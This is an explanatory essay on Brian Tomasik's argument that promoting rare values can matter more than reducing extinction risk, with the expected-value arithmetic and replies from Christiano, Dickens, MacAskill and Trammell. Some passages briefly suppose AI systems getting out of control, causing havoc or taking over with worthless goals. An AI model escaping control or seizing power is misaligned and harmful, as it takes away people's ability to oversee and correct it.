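# Brian Tomasik's "Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk"

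## What does the essay claim, and whom does it address?

The American writer Brian Tomasik published the essay *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk* on April 6, 2013. In it, he argues that people with unusual values can often do more good, by their own standards, by winning supporters for those values than by making human survival more likely. "Values spreading" means trying to change what people care about so that the long-term future goes better; later writers also call it moral advocacy. Tomasik has since come to disagree with the essay on one point, concerning cooperation between people with different values.

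Tomasik writes about ethics, animal welfare and the far future from a perspective that his own short biography calls suffering-focused. He worked as a software engineer at Microsoft until 2013, when he helped start the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), a think tank that looks for ways to reduce suffering in the long-run future. According to the entry *Brian Tomasik* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, he did perhaps more than anyone else to establish the field of wild animal welfare.

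### Why survival usually comes first

Longtermists hold that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously, and many conclude that the first task is to keep humanity alive. They reason that if our descendants settle other star systems, the people and other minds living then could vastly outnumber everyone who has lived so far. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, a later essay from the effective altruism movement, places most of the expected value of the future in scenarios where humanity colonizes space, because they contain most of the beings. Extinction would rule out those scenarios. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the loss of so much possible good "astronomical waste".

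Extinction means that humanity dies out. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of the future's possible value, such as a tyranny that never ends. Tomasik's essay is mostly about extinction, which matters to its argument because an extinct humanity could not colonize space.

A lover of music and a believer in justice both need people to exist, so survival also looks like the one cause that people with quite different ideals should agree on. Tomasik disputes the inference from this that each of them should work on survival.

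Tomasik's essay, published on his website Reducing Suffering, introduces a character called Bob, a consequentialist (someone who judges actions by their outcomes) who wants to maximize some quantity Z. Bob expects future people to turn whole solar systems into Matrioshka brains (hypothetical computers built as nested shells around a star to use all its energy) that could simulate vast amounts of Z. So he decides that getting humanity safely into space matters most.

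Tomasik compares this with what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the giant cheesecake fallacy. Yudkowsky's example is the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligent machine could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and computing power keeps getting cheaper. The Alignment Forum's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* traces the passage to a 2006 paper by Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence and global risk. Yudkowsky objects that the inference "leaps directly from capability to actuality", without explaining why anyone would want the cheesecakes. He was criticizing both hopeful and fearful arguments about AI. The LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* gives an example of each. One is that we should not build an AI because it could wipe out humanity, and the other is that we should because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. Both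 rest on the unstated assumption that the AI would decide to do what it could do.

Tomasik extends the point from machines to human descendants, who may be able to make any amount of Z but have no interest in doing so. How much this should worry Bob depends on what Z is, because his argument omits the premise that future people will want Z, and that premise is sometimes true. If Z is friendship or good music, they very likely will want it, and Bob's inference holds once he adds the premise. Tomasik likewise says that the problem grows with how parochial one's intuitions are compared with everyone else's.

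### The argument in words

The essay's argument depends on a value that few people share. Its example is utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Tomasik describes filling the universe with it as the dream of positive-leaning utilitarians. Utilitarians in general want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, but positive-leaning ones give relatively more weight to creating happiness and negative-leaning ones to preventing suffering. The difference is one of degree. Tomasik reports that most people would find utilitronium boring and pointless, a kind of wireheading (stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly), and that some would call it a dystopia.

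Bob's first option is to work against extinction. Most people already want to prevent it because they do not want to die or lose their children, neighbours or projects. Tomasik expects governments to spend billions on safeguards for these reasons. He grants that they fall well short of what a positive-leaning utilitarian sees at stake, since few people worry about galaxies that nobody will settle. But the cause has plenty of natural supporters, and progress on it is hard, so one more worker makes little difference.

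Alternatively, Bob might promote utilitronium, which few other people do. Utilitronium might be easy to create once somebody wanted it, and the intuition that it matters is "probably not too hard to spread". Tomasik adds in the summary that values seem more malleable and more arbitrary than things like whether humanity goes extinct. Bob therefore has more leverage as an advocate than he would have working to prevent extinction.

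Both halves rest on a claim about stakes. Two weeks before the essay appeared, in a forum post called *How to not support extinction-risk reduction* (2013), Tomasik suggested that the difference between a future with utilitronium and one without could be something like a thousand times the difference between survival and extinction. The essay makes a similar comparison through Bob, who thinks a flourishing civilization spread over many stars is worth hardly more than an empty universe if it makes no utilitronium. Many readers will reasonably disagree with Bob. Someone who thinks ordinary good lives in the far future would be worth a great deal has much more to lose from extinction than Bob does, and much less to gain from converting others.

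The other doubtful step in the argument is persuasion. Low support for an idea does not show that supporters are easy to find. People may not have been asked yet, or they may have heard the idea and disliked it, as Tomasik's own account of the common reaction suggests. In a thread about the essay on Felicifia, a utilitarian discussion forum, titled *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, a member writing as Hedonic Treader proposed dropping the word "utilitronium", except perhaps among rationalists. The member suggested describing something people could empathize with instead, such as simulated human minds doing things they love, on cheap hardware, with no need for any of them to suffer, but admitted that most people reject even that. Tomasik agreed about the name. He also concedes in the essay's summary that factors outside anyone's control may decide most of the support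 utilitronium ever gets. The case therefore rests on the hope that a modest number of converts is a large proportional gain when supporters are very few, which the essay expresses in a formula, rather than on utilitronium becoming popular.

Another member of the forum, Arepo, thought Tomasik was considering too few alternatives. Assuming humanity survives, spreading values is only one way to improve the future, and it might work as well to start a habit that makes people happy and passes from person to person, as holding doors open for others once did. Tomasik replied that people already approve of holding doors, whereas hardly anyone supports utilitronium, and that he could think of no indirect method likely to beat direct advocacy per dollar. This reply is reasonable for utilitronium but weaker for people whose values are more common. Tomasik's March post had made a broader claim, that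 even people without idiosyncratic values may have more leverage in guiding the future through critical decisions than in adding one more voice for survival.

### An argument written for other people

Tomasik does not want utilitronium. According to *History of this website* on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he was an ordinary utilitarian until 2006 and thought creating new happiness was a moral priority. That year, partly influenced by the philosopher David Pearce, he came to think that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture. This puts him near suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that includes negative utilitarianism. The EA Forum's *Suffering-focused ethics* defines these views by the primary moral importance they give to alleviating suffering.

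From that position, it is doubtful whether survival is good. Tomasik has "mixed feelings" about efforts to reduce extinction risk because colonizing space might produce astronomical amounts of suffering, since the technology that could fill solar systems with happy minds could also fill them with tormented ones. His main argument therefore supposes that reducing extinction risk is a good idea. Even then, he writes, he would still expect far more from promoting the desire for utilitronium. In the Felicifia thread, he said more bluntly that he was "not actually out to sell the idea" but was explaining what people who care a lot about pleasure ought to do.

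The March post suggests why Tomasik addressed the essay to people already working against extinction. He first wrote the post for a private forum of negative and negative-leaning utilitarians. Bringing new people into effective altruism, or even just talking to them about the far future, might turn some of them into campaigners against extinction, which could do net harm from a suffering-focused point of view. Tomasik was unsure about the harm, and put the chance that even negative utilitarians should support work against extinction at 25 to 30 percent. He proposed approaching people who already did such work, since this would not risk creating new campaigners. Some might turn out to lean toward negative utilitarianism. He thought there was a strong case for the rest to work on making the future better rather than making sure there is one. He considered it quite feasible to change the minds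 of 3 percent of them, and did not rule out 25 percent or more.

The April essay makes that case at length and in terms its audience could accept, so it reads like the next step in the plan, though Tomasik does not describe it that way. He had an interest in the conclusion, because someone who feared space colonization would have had some reason to be pleased if positive-leaning utilitarians left extinction risk to others. He was open about this, having posted the March piece publicly, and he states his position at the top of the essay. His interest does not affect the argument, which takes the reader's values as given and concerns only where effort would achieve the most.

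The essay's conclusion applies as it stands to readers who lean positive about human survival, since they are choosing between two goods, preventing extinction and spreading their values. For readers who share Tomasik's doubts about survival, preventing extinction may not be good at all, so they need a different starting point for the comparison.

### Other unusual values

Utilitronium is only the motivating example. Tomasik lists other value systems to which similar reasoning applies, and says that there are many more.

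The essay considers what people with different values could aim for. An egoist who wants as many happy copies of himself as possible should put life extension, wealth and fame ahead of risks to the whole planet. Tomasik doubts that most egoists want this, since one copy may be enough for them, perhaps with a few backups. Someone who values complexity could aim for computational futures with much more complex structures than average. Someone who values knowledge, especially a particular kind such as proofs in number theory, could aim for a civilization that devotes far more resources to it than others would. Someone who wants there to be a lot of life could aim for enormous numbers of very small organisms. A Christian who wants to win as many souls as possible could simulate vast numbers of tiny minds that regard Jesus as their savior. The last example is someone who values cheesecake, which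 the future will probably not contain much of unless someone makes an effort to produce it.

The list is partly a joke, but everyone on it meets the argument's requirements. Each person wants something that a determined civilization could produce in far greater quantity than an ordinary one would, and cannot count on anyone else to produce it. The egoist is an odd case, because becoming rich and living longer are not ways of spreading values. The broader rule from the March post still applies to every item: a person who wants to maximize X should probably work on X rather than on survival as such. When X depends on what a whole civilization chooses to do, the usual way to work on it is to persuade others.

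The list includes neither concern for animals nor concern for digital minds, which are possible minds that run on computers and may be able to suffer or be happy. Tomasik has written a great deal about both elsewhere, and many readers now meet the argument in connection with them, but the essay does not use either as its worked example.

### Publication, and an objection about money

Tomasik posted the essay on the Felicifia forum as well as on his own site. The opening post of the Felicifia thread now contains only a notice that he has moved the text to his site, then at utilitarian-essays.com, and is still glad to discuss it on the forum. In the autumn of 2014 he moved the whole site to reducing-suffering.org, its present address. He edits his pages constantly as his views change, so the current text differs in places from that of April 2013. Later additions include the note of disagreement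 at the top and the last of the four numbered objections, which came out of an exchange on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and artificial intelligence, where a member had posted a link to the essay on April 7.

One commenter challenged the premise that almost everyone has some incentive to invest in preventing extinction, asking who these people are, what they are working on, and what their budget is. Tomasik called this a good point and added to the essay the objection that extinction risk does not attract the funding one would expect if nearly everyone had a reason to pay for it.

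Tomasik argues that a lot of work that lowers extinction risk goes by other names, such as biosecurity, nuclear nonproliferation, and general efforts to prevent hostility between states. AI safety had not yet received huge investment, but he expected that to change as AI systems got out of control and caused local problems. He estimated that more than 99 percent of catastrophic risks are not extinction risks, so he expected governments to see smaller disasters first and then spend more on safeguards.

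A LessWrong commenter immediately objected to the second part, arguing that once an AI is out of control it is too late for AI safety, and that waiting for a small accident to alert people is dangerous when an event is improbable but would have a very high impact. Tomasik thought that many systems short of superhuman ability would probably cause havoc first, and that a leap from roughly 2013 technology to superhuman AI within days was relatively unlikely. The essay's answer depends on his guess that warnings would come before a disaster.

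Tomasik had supplied a better objection a few weeks earlier. In the comments on the March post, Hedonic Treader wrote that practically all powerful institutions want to preserve themselves. Tomasik replied that they do, but not nearly as much as people who campaign against extinction want them to. He argued that most people do not regard the death of everyone as much worse than the death of 99 percent. For an individual, the end of the world is not that much worse than dying, and people accept a higher risk of death in their jobs in exchange for other benefits. He could easily imagine scientists risking life on Earth for their careers, companies for profit and governments for geopolitical advantage. If that is right, people can agree that extinction would be terrible and still seriously neglect the risk, which somewhat weakens the essay's contrast between a crowded cause and an empty one.

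Tomasik argues that even if budgets for reducing extinction risk are low, what the money achieves also matters. In his view, so much of the risk is beyond anyone's control that reducing it is difficult even if few people are trying, while nobody has yet approached the first people open to persuasion about utilitronium. It seemed to him far easier to increase support for utilitronium by 1 percent than to reduce the likelihood of extinction by 1 percent.

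## Does the arithmetic favour spreading values?

Tomasik puts the argument into a short formula. In it, N people compete to decide what the far future looks like, U of them want utilitronium, and P is the probability that humanity colonizes space. Tomasik guesses that P is above 10 percent, maybe above 40, and that U/N would stay below 10 percent even among rational post-humans. On Bob's scale, a universe rich in utilitronium is worth 1, an empty one is worth 0, and one full of the things most people want is worth roughly 0.

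If humanity does reach the stars, perhaps each of the N people has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, in which case the supporters of utilitronium win with probability U/N. Or perhaps everyone gets an equal slice of the resources, and U/N of them go to utilitronium. Either way, the expected value of the future for Bob is

V = P × U/N

Raising either factor of a product by 1 percent raises the whole product by 1 percent. So Bob can ignore the sizes of P and U/N and compare only X, the percentage by which he could raise P, with Y, the percentage by which he could raise U for the same money.

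If P = 0.4 and U/N = 0.01, then V = 0.004. An organization that raises P by 0.1 percent takes it to 0.4004 and adds 0.000004 to V. One that raises the number of supporters by 5 percent takes their share to 0.0105 and adds 0.0002, which is fifty times as much because 5 percent is fifty times 0.1 percent. Both percentages come from Tomasik, who guesses on Reducing Suffering that a multi-million-dollar organization would be lucky to cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, but that a similar one could plausibly add 1, 5 or 10 percent to the supporters of utilitronium.

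The percentages don't show how many people Bob has to persuade. Tomasik gives a case where spreading values has no advantage. With 50 million supporters among 500 million competitors, 50,000 converts increase the number of supporters by only 0.1 percent, which is no better than X. If we keep the same number of competitors and converts but start with 5 million supporters, the 1 percent share in the worked example, the increase is 1 percent and spreading values wins by a factor of ten. Bob would need 250,000 converts to win by a factor of fifty.

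Converting C people adds P × C/N to the value of the future, however many supporters there already are. Holding a rare view makes survival worth less to Bob, because a surviving civilization probably won't build what he wants, but it doesn't make each convert worth more. The first converts to a rare view may also be easier to win, but that is a separate claim about persuasion.

The arithmetic assumes that a view's influence is proportional to its number of supporters. If majorities decide everything, raising support from 1 percent to 1.05 percent achieves nothing. Converting a handful of the right people could matter more than a mass movement if a few well-placed people make the decisions.

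### When an ordinary future is worth something

The assumption that ordinary futures are worth nothing matters a great deal, and Tomasik relaxes it. Call the value of a future without utilitronium E, somewhere between 0 and 1, and write u for U/N. The value of the future becomes

V = P × [u + (1 − u)E]

Work on survival now looks better, because it also preserves the ordinary futures. For very small u, Tomasik puts the ratio of its value to that of spreading values at (X/Y) × (1 + E/u). With u = 10⁻⁵ and E = 10⁻⁴, the ratio is 11X/Y, so spreading values is worth more only if Y is more than eleven times X. That is still easy to reach. If 10⁻⁵ of 500 million people are supporters, there are 5,000 of them, and if X is 0.1 percent, Bob needs to increase their number by just over 1.1 percent, or about 55 people. Tomasik finds it easy to imagine X/Y at 1/1000 or lower, which in this case would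 mean at least doubling the 5,000.

His ratio is an approximation. It treats 1 − u as 1, and it credits each gain in influence with the full value of utilitronium, although the gain displaces an ordinary future worth E. Without these shortcuts, raising u by Y percent adds Y% × P × u(1 − E), while raising P by X percent adds X% × P × [u + (1 − u)E]. Spreading values therefore wins when

Y/X > [u + (1 − u)E] / [u(1 − E)]

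The right-hand side simplifies to 1 + E/[u(1 − E)]. With Tomasik's tiny E it is still 11, to two decimal places. With larger values it climbs quickly:

| Value of an ordinary future (E) | Y/X needed if u = 0.1 | Y/X needed if u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 901 |

In the worked example, where Y/X = 50 and u = 0.01, spreading values remains the better choice as long as E is below about 0.33. Above that, Bob should work on survival. The rarity of his values also no longer helps much. If E is 0.5 and X is 0.1 percent, he needs at least 500,000 converts out of 500 million, however few supporters he starts with.

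Tomasik thinks E is probably below 1/1000. Someone who takes that literally would give up a guaranteed, ordinary good future for a 1-in-500 chance of utilitronium, with extinction otherwise. Many people who like the idea of utilitronium would be reluctant to take this bet. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill is reluctant to take a much milder one in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum. He imagines a peaceful, very happy civilization confined to our solar system, and finds it problematic to swap that for a 10 percent chance of one twenty times the size and a 90 percent chance of extinction. He adds that theories on which extra value tapers off have serious problems of their own. But anyone who shares his reluctance is using an E far above Tomasik's.

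E could also be negative, meaning that an ordinary future is worse than an empty universe. If it is only slightly negative, survival still has positive expected value, but spreading values can be the better choice even when Y is smaller than X. At u = 0.1 and E = −0.05, Y need only be about half of X. Once E drops below −u/(1 − u), the future as a whole has negative expected value and raising P does harm. This threshold is about −0.11 when u is 0.1 and about −0.01 when u is 0.01, so for someone with very rare values, even a mildly bad ordinary future is enough to make survival undesirable. New supporters still help in that case, and help more than they would at a higher E, because they replace something bad with something good.

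### Where the inputs come from

Tomasik multiplies an X percent cut in extinction risk by P, as if the cut raised the chance of colonization by X percent, which it generally doesn't. If extinction is the only way to fail, the risk is 1 − P, and cutting it by 1 percent raises P by (1 − P)/P percent. At P = 0.4, a 0.1 percent cut in risk therefore raises P by 0.15 percent, and values spreading's lead falls from 50 to 33. At P = 0.8, the same cut raises P by only 0.025 percent, and the lead grows to 200.

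Humanity might also survive without colonizing space. If reducing extinction risk does not change the odds that survivors colonize space, the conversion factor depends only on the extinction risk, r, and equals r/(1 − r). Estimates of r vary widely. In Tremlett's symposium, Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the research group Forethought, put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out this century well below 1 percent, counting surviving AI systems as life. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI and does not count them, put it at about 90 percent on the present course. If r is 1 percent, the factor is about 0.01 and the lead of 50 grows to nearly 5,000. If r is 90 percent, the factor is 9 and the lead shrinks to less than 6.

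The figures for X and Y are even less certain. Tomasik gives no budget more specific than "multi-million-dollar", and nobody had measured what either kind of organization achieves per dollar. In a footnote he calls the numbers "hand-wavy" and explains that U/N means the share of supporters in the far future, which may rise by itself or fall back after a campaign has raised it. He thinks a change of at least a few percent in expectation is not implausible. Y therefore depends on the far future, so no organization could measure it at the end of the year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests a tenfold discount for fading values, which would shrink a lead from 50 to 5.

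Michael Dickens, an effective altruist donor who had until recently considered values spreading the most important cause, made the same complaint in 2015. He saw no obvious flaw in Tomasik's mathematics but gave it little weight because the inputs come from the reader's intuition rather than from evidence about what people value and how easily they change. He pointed out that even animal charities struggle to tell whether they reduce meat consumption, let alone whether they change anyone's moral judgments.

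This criticism is fair, but it also applies to X. Dickens describes the evidence on both sides as fairly weak. He favoured survival partly because he expects values to improve with time and knowledge, and a civilization that lasts longer has more chance to get them right. That expectation raises u in the formula, which makes survival worth more.

### Surviving and Flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, uses the same two-factor structure. They measure value as the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe, on a scale where extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of the outcomes a person considers possible.

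Surviving, or S, is the probability that nothing happens this century to all but guarantee a future within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. Extinction would do that, and so would a takeover by AI with worthless goals. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe happens, either this century or later. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can now change the odds of surviving later centuries, which lets them drop those odds from the comparison. What remains is

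expected value ≈ S × F

A 1 percent increase in S is worth as much as a 1 percent increase in F, as in Tomasik's formula. MacAskill and Trammell, however, also ask how much each factor can grow. Suppose S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent. S can grow by only a quarter before reaching 100 percent, but F can grow tenfold. Eliminating the risk to survival would raise the expected value of the future from 8 to 10 percent of the best feasible value. Eliminating the shortfall in flourishing would raise it from 8 to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill notes that raising F from 10 to just 12.5 percent would do as much good as ending all risk to survival.

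The ratio of 36 depends on the guesses for S and F. The range MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable gives ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and they settle on something like 100. The conclusion that improving F has the greater scale is less sensitive to these guesses, because it holds whenever S is larger than F. In a comment on *Should We Aim for Flourishing Over Mere Survival?*, MacAskill noted that if F is 10 percent, it holds as long as the risk of existential catastrophe is below 90 percent, though the argument weakens as the risk rises.

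MacAskill and Trammell also question Tomasik's assumption that the two factors are independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. The averages are 10 and 20 percent. If somebody then prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the odds are 95 percent that the world is the badly run one. The expected value of the future saved is therefore only 1.9 percent, about a fifth of the average. They admit that the correlation could run the other way. For example, if computing power can yield much more intelligence than people now think, both the danger from AI and the value of a good future would be greater.

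The model assumes that F is positive. *Better Futures*, the essay series it belongs to, says little about futures worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review on the EA Forum, criticizes one of the essays for treating value as a product of factors between zero and one, which rules such futures out. Moorhouse, who co-wrote that essay, explained in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series leaves them aside to keep the argument focused, not because they are very unlikely. He also warned that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value isn't necessarily barren, since a world far better than ours might score close to zero on this scale. The same warning applies to the 0 that Bob assigns to every future without utilitronium.

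### Neglectedness and tractability

Scale is not enough to set priorities. The review takes the multiplication literally and supposes hundreds of factors, so that an average future is worth perhaps 10⁻²⁰ of the best one. On scale alone, flourishing would then be astronomically more important than survival, even if almost nothing could improve it. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this conclusion by also considering how neglected each problem is and how much progress extra work would bring.

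MacAskill and Trammell agree with Tomasik that survival has far more natural supporters. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. Tremlett doubted that a measure meant for small trade-offs can be applied to one this large, and MacAskill and Trammell do not expect anyone to spend the trillion. They take the figure as a sign of latent demand, which warnings of danger could turn into money and political attention. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival.

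Tyler John, an adviser to philanthropists, raised a complication in the symposium. He regards attempts to redirect the long-term future as, roughly, power grabs by people with particular values, and powerful people already compete hard for power. But few people are competing over changes that would shift power only in the distant future.

The demand for survival can also count against Tomasik. MacAskill and Trammell point out that it may be much easier to appeal to a desire people already have than to make them care about something new. They list other reasons for pessimism about flourishing. A single foundation or company can stockpile protective equipment or fund AI safety research, but rules for space or for the treatment of AI systems need wide agreement, and some may face active opposition. The work may also fail to produce results before superintelligent AI arrives.

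Their main reason for optimism is that preventing AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, and research and new organizations have since made it tractable. One success is weak evidence, and they still rate work on flourishing 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. That roughly cancels flourishing's advantage in neglectedness but leaves its hundredfold advantage in scale. Yet they conclude only that flourishing is at least comparable in priority to survival, because tractability is the estimate they trust least.

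Even if they are right, Bob cannot simply apply their result to his own case, because he has already settled on utilitronium. MacAskill thinks we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best futures look like, and calls committing to a particular vision today "a great mistake". He wants society to reach what he calls viatopia, a state from which it can guide itself toward a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. His suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power and improving how people make large decisions. These are closer to the wider range of alternatives that Arepo wanted Tomasik to consider. An argument for improving F may therefore support better institutions without supporting the promotion of utilitronium.

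In a post for the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), David Manheim questioned whether anyone can improve F reliably. He argued that we have a fair idea of where the main existential risks come from and know some ways to reduce them, if only by not creating them, but that there are endless possible futures in which humanity survives and hardly anyone has explored them. He finds it plausible that most attempts to improve these futures would help in many of them and do harm in many others, and that we can't know the odds. In Tomasik's terms, Y would then be an average of gains and losses, and could be close to zero even for a campaign that changed many minds.

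This is a bigger problem for MacAskill than for Bob, who at least knows what he wants more of. But Bob still has to predict how a campaign will affect people's values centuries later, including any backlash. Another forum member answered Manheim with a list of movements that deliberately changed the world, including the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage. Manheim mostly agreed, though he thought the reply overstated the role of community organizing. These movements are good evidence that people can shift values and laws for generations, but we can't tell from a few centuries of history whether such changes last for the millennia that Bob's formula requires.

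## Would promoted values last, and is promoting them uncooperative?

Tomasik does not expect most values to last. On the website Reducing Suffering, he calls them "fleeting like the wind" and cites changes in human tastes in fashion, theology and ethics. He argues that organisms have to become more intelligent because they must all adapt to the same real world, but he sees no similar mechanism pushing them toward the things he cares about. He is responding to readers who trust future generations to discover the right values. But if values change so easily, the ones Bob spreads could soon change too.

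Tomasik concedes that promoted values will very likely change through random drift or Darwinian competition. His argument relies on some chance of value lock-in, in which the values guiding civilization become fixed for a very long time. This could happen if, in the next few centuries, humanity creates a singleton, a single power that controls everything, with mechanisms that preserve its goals indefinitely. Separate regions of space could also keep their own values without a singleton, as long as they had such mechanisms and no outside power took them over.

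Advocacy may still be Bob's better choice even if lock-in is unlikely. Tomasik suggests treating the failure to lock in human values as a kind of extinction. That lowers P in his formula, which doesn't affect Bob's choice as long as he thinks a civilization with drifting values is worth about as little as an empty universe. It is a bigger problem if the extra support Bob wins fades before lock-in, because that reduces the value of advocacy alone. If half of that support disappears every fifty years, a quarter is left after one century and less than 2 percent after three. Advocacy's fifty-to-one lead would fall to about twelve to one if lock-in came after a century, and would be gone if it took three.

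So a lot depends on how soon lock-in might come. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might be locked in this century. Jacy Reese Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, guesses that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable, has a significant chance of causing lock-in. But a critic of MacAskill, writing in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calls it contentious that society is relatively plastic now, that we can shape future values, and that history tends to go from early plasticity to later rigidity. Within months of the essay, Tomasik himself had doubts, calling it "very tricky" in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) to preserve goals in digital agents that keep learning and changing for billions of years.

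The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* suggests that advocacy could matter even if values eventually return to some equilibrium, because new supporters can work on pivotal events in the coming decades, such as the development of advanced AI. Their values would only need to last for a career. This is plausible, but Bob would then be recruiting colleagues rather than spreading lasting values, and he would have to show that recruiting them does more good than doing the work himself.

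### Christiano's reply

Christiano's *Against moral advocacy* (2013), published about ten weeks after Tomasik's essay, considers trying to make people care more about animals, God, ancestors or each other in the hope of eventually changing how society uses its resources. Christiano finds it far-fetched that this would work, but his main objection is that "even if it were possible it would not be particularly desirable". Dickens quotes the post's estimate that convincing another 10 percent of the world to share Christiano's values would raise the value of the future by less than 1 percent through the effect on far-future values. Anthis quotes Christiano's claim that "the space of all human values is not very broad", which is one of Christiano's reasons for expecting values to converge.

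Dickens reads the estimate as a tenfold discount for values that fade. But Christiano could reach a similar figure without any fading if he thought a future shaped by other people's values would be nearly as good as one shaped by his own. If an ordinary future is worth 0.9 of the ideal one, permanently converting a tenth of the world closes a tenth of the gap, which adds about 1 percent. Bob can't use that figure, because he thinks an ordinary future is worth almost nothing. Whether Christiano's reply works against Bob depends on whether enough reflection would lead other people to want utilitronium, or lead Bob to stop wanting it.

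Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that people's values will converge. People today mostly agree on goods like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. Once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, a life designed for maximum pleasure may look very different from one designed to satisfy preferences. People also have practical reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Finally, hardly anyone has reflected on their values for very long, and people whose views are close now may move far apart as they reflect more.

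Better advice from AI might not help much, because people might only ask it how to get what they already want, or might dislike what their more reflective selves would recommend. Forethought adds that if there are moral facts, the correct view may seem so alien to most people that they don't want to act on it. If there are no moral facts, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

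This seems right about exact agreement, which Bob needs if only one narrow kind of future has much value. Someone content with any of a wide range of good futures needs much less convergence, and so can more easily share Christiano's optimism.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Crooked Timber critic also objects that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. Christiano's complaint about advocacy is more practical. As the Center on Long-Term Risk summarizes it, if we spread our values, other groups will spread opposing ones, with no net change.

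A small example shows how this can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two equally strong factions want different futures, each worth 1 to its own side and 0 to the other. Humanity has a 40 percent chance of colonizing space, and each faction can add 5 percentage points by working on survival. Alternatively, it can campaign for its own values. A faction that campaigns alone ends up with 60 percent of the resources, but if both campaign, their efforts cancel out and they get half each. The expected value for one faction is then:

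| | Other faction works on survival | Other faction campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| **It works on survival** | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| **It campaigns** | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Each side does better by campaigning, whatever the other side does. Yet if both campaign, each gets 0.20, but each would get 0.25 if both worked on survival. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which campaigning is "defection".

Tomasik considers a free-rider problem in which everyone promotes their own values and nobody works on preventing extinction. He answers that one person's choice barely affects what others do. He thinks the total risk would hardly change even if every effective altruist stopped working on extinction, because most of that risk is beyond anyone's control and ordinary people would still want to survive. He also considers what would happen if nine friends with different values followed Bob's example. The lost survival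 work would then be ten times Bob's, but values spreading might be ten or a hundred times as effective. Someone as influential as Nick Bostrom might draw a hundred people away from survival work, but could also win dozens of supporters for utilitronium.

This is a reasonable answer about extinction, but it doesn't address campaigns that cancel each other out, because Y includes the supporters Bob gains but not his rivals' response. Every faction can also say that its own choice makes little difference to the others, and they all end up defecting as a result.

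Tomasik later wrote, in a note at the top of the essay, that he now disagrees with it "insofar as it encourages defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas". He credits Christiano's post, whose arguments he had at first resisted, and says that the strategic value of compromise is more persuasive than he had realized. He does not revise the arithmetic, but he gives up the advice to act on it without regard to what other factions could achieve together.

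The end of the essay already suggests how they might do so. Some decision theorists argue that people who reason alike will choose alike, so Bob would make others more likely to cooperate by cooperating himself. Tomasik thinks the correlation between Bob's choices and theirs is probably too small for this to work. He recommends building institutions that make agreements possible.

### What factions can gain from a deal

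*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, which Tomasik first wrote six weeks after Christiano's post, argues for such agreements. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most wild habitats disappear. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will decide the future. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If they are equally likely to win, each has an expected value of 50 from fighting.

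They could also make a deal, since the two sides don't want exactly opposite things. The welfarists might remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulated animals that don't suffer. If the ecologists think this is about 60 percent as good as winning, both sides get 60 for certain.

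Tomasik acknowledges that each side's share in such a bargain depends on its power, or roughly its chance of winning. The ecologists would turn down 60 if they had an 80 percent chance of getting 100. Factions therefore still have some incentive to campaign, because one that grows before the negotiations can demand more. Tomasik himself expects the movement against wild animal suffering to grow, so he would not settle early for too little, much as the founders of a startup might refuse to sell. To end the contest, factions would have to agree on shares before spending heavily to increase them.

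Some people would also refuse a fair deal. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, half of it is worth M²/4 to this person, but a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2. He thinks such people are rare.

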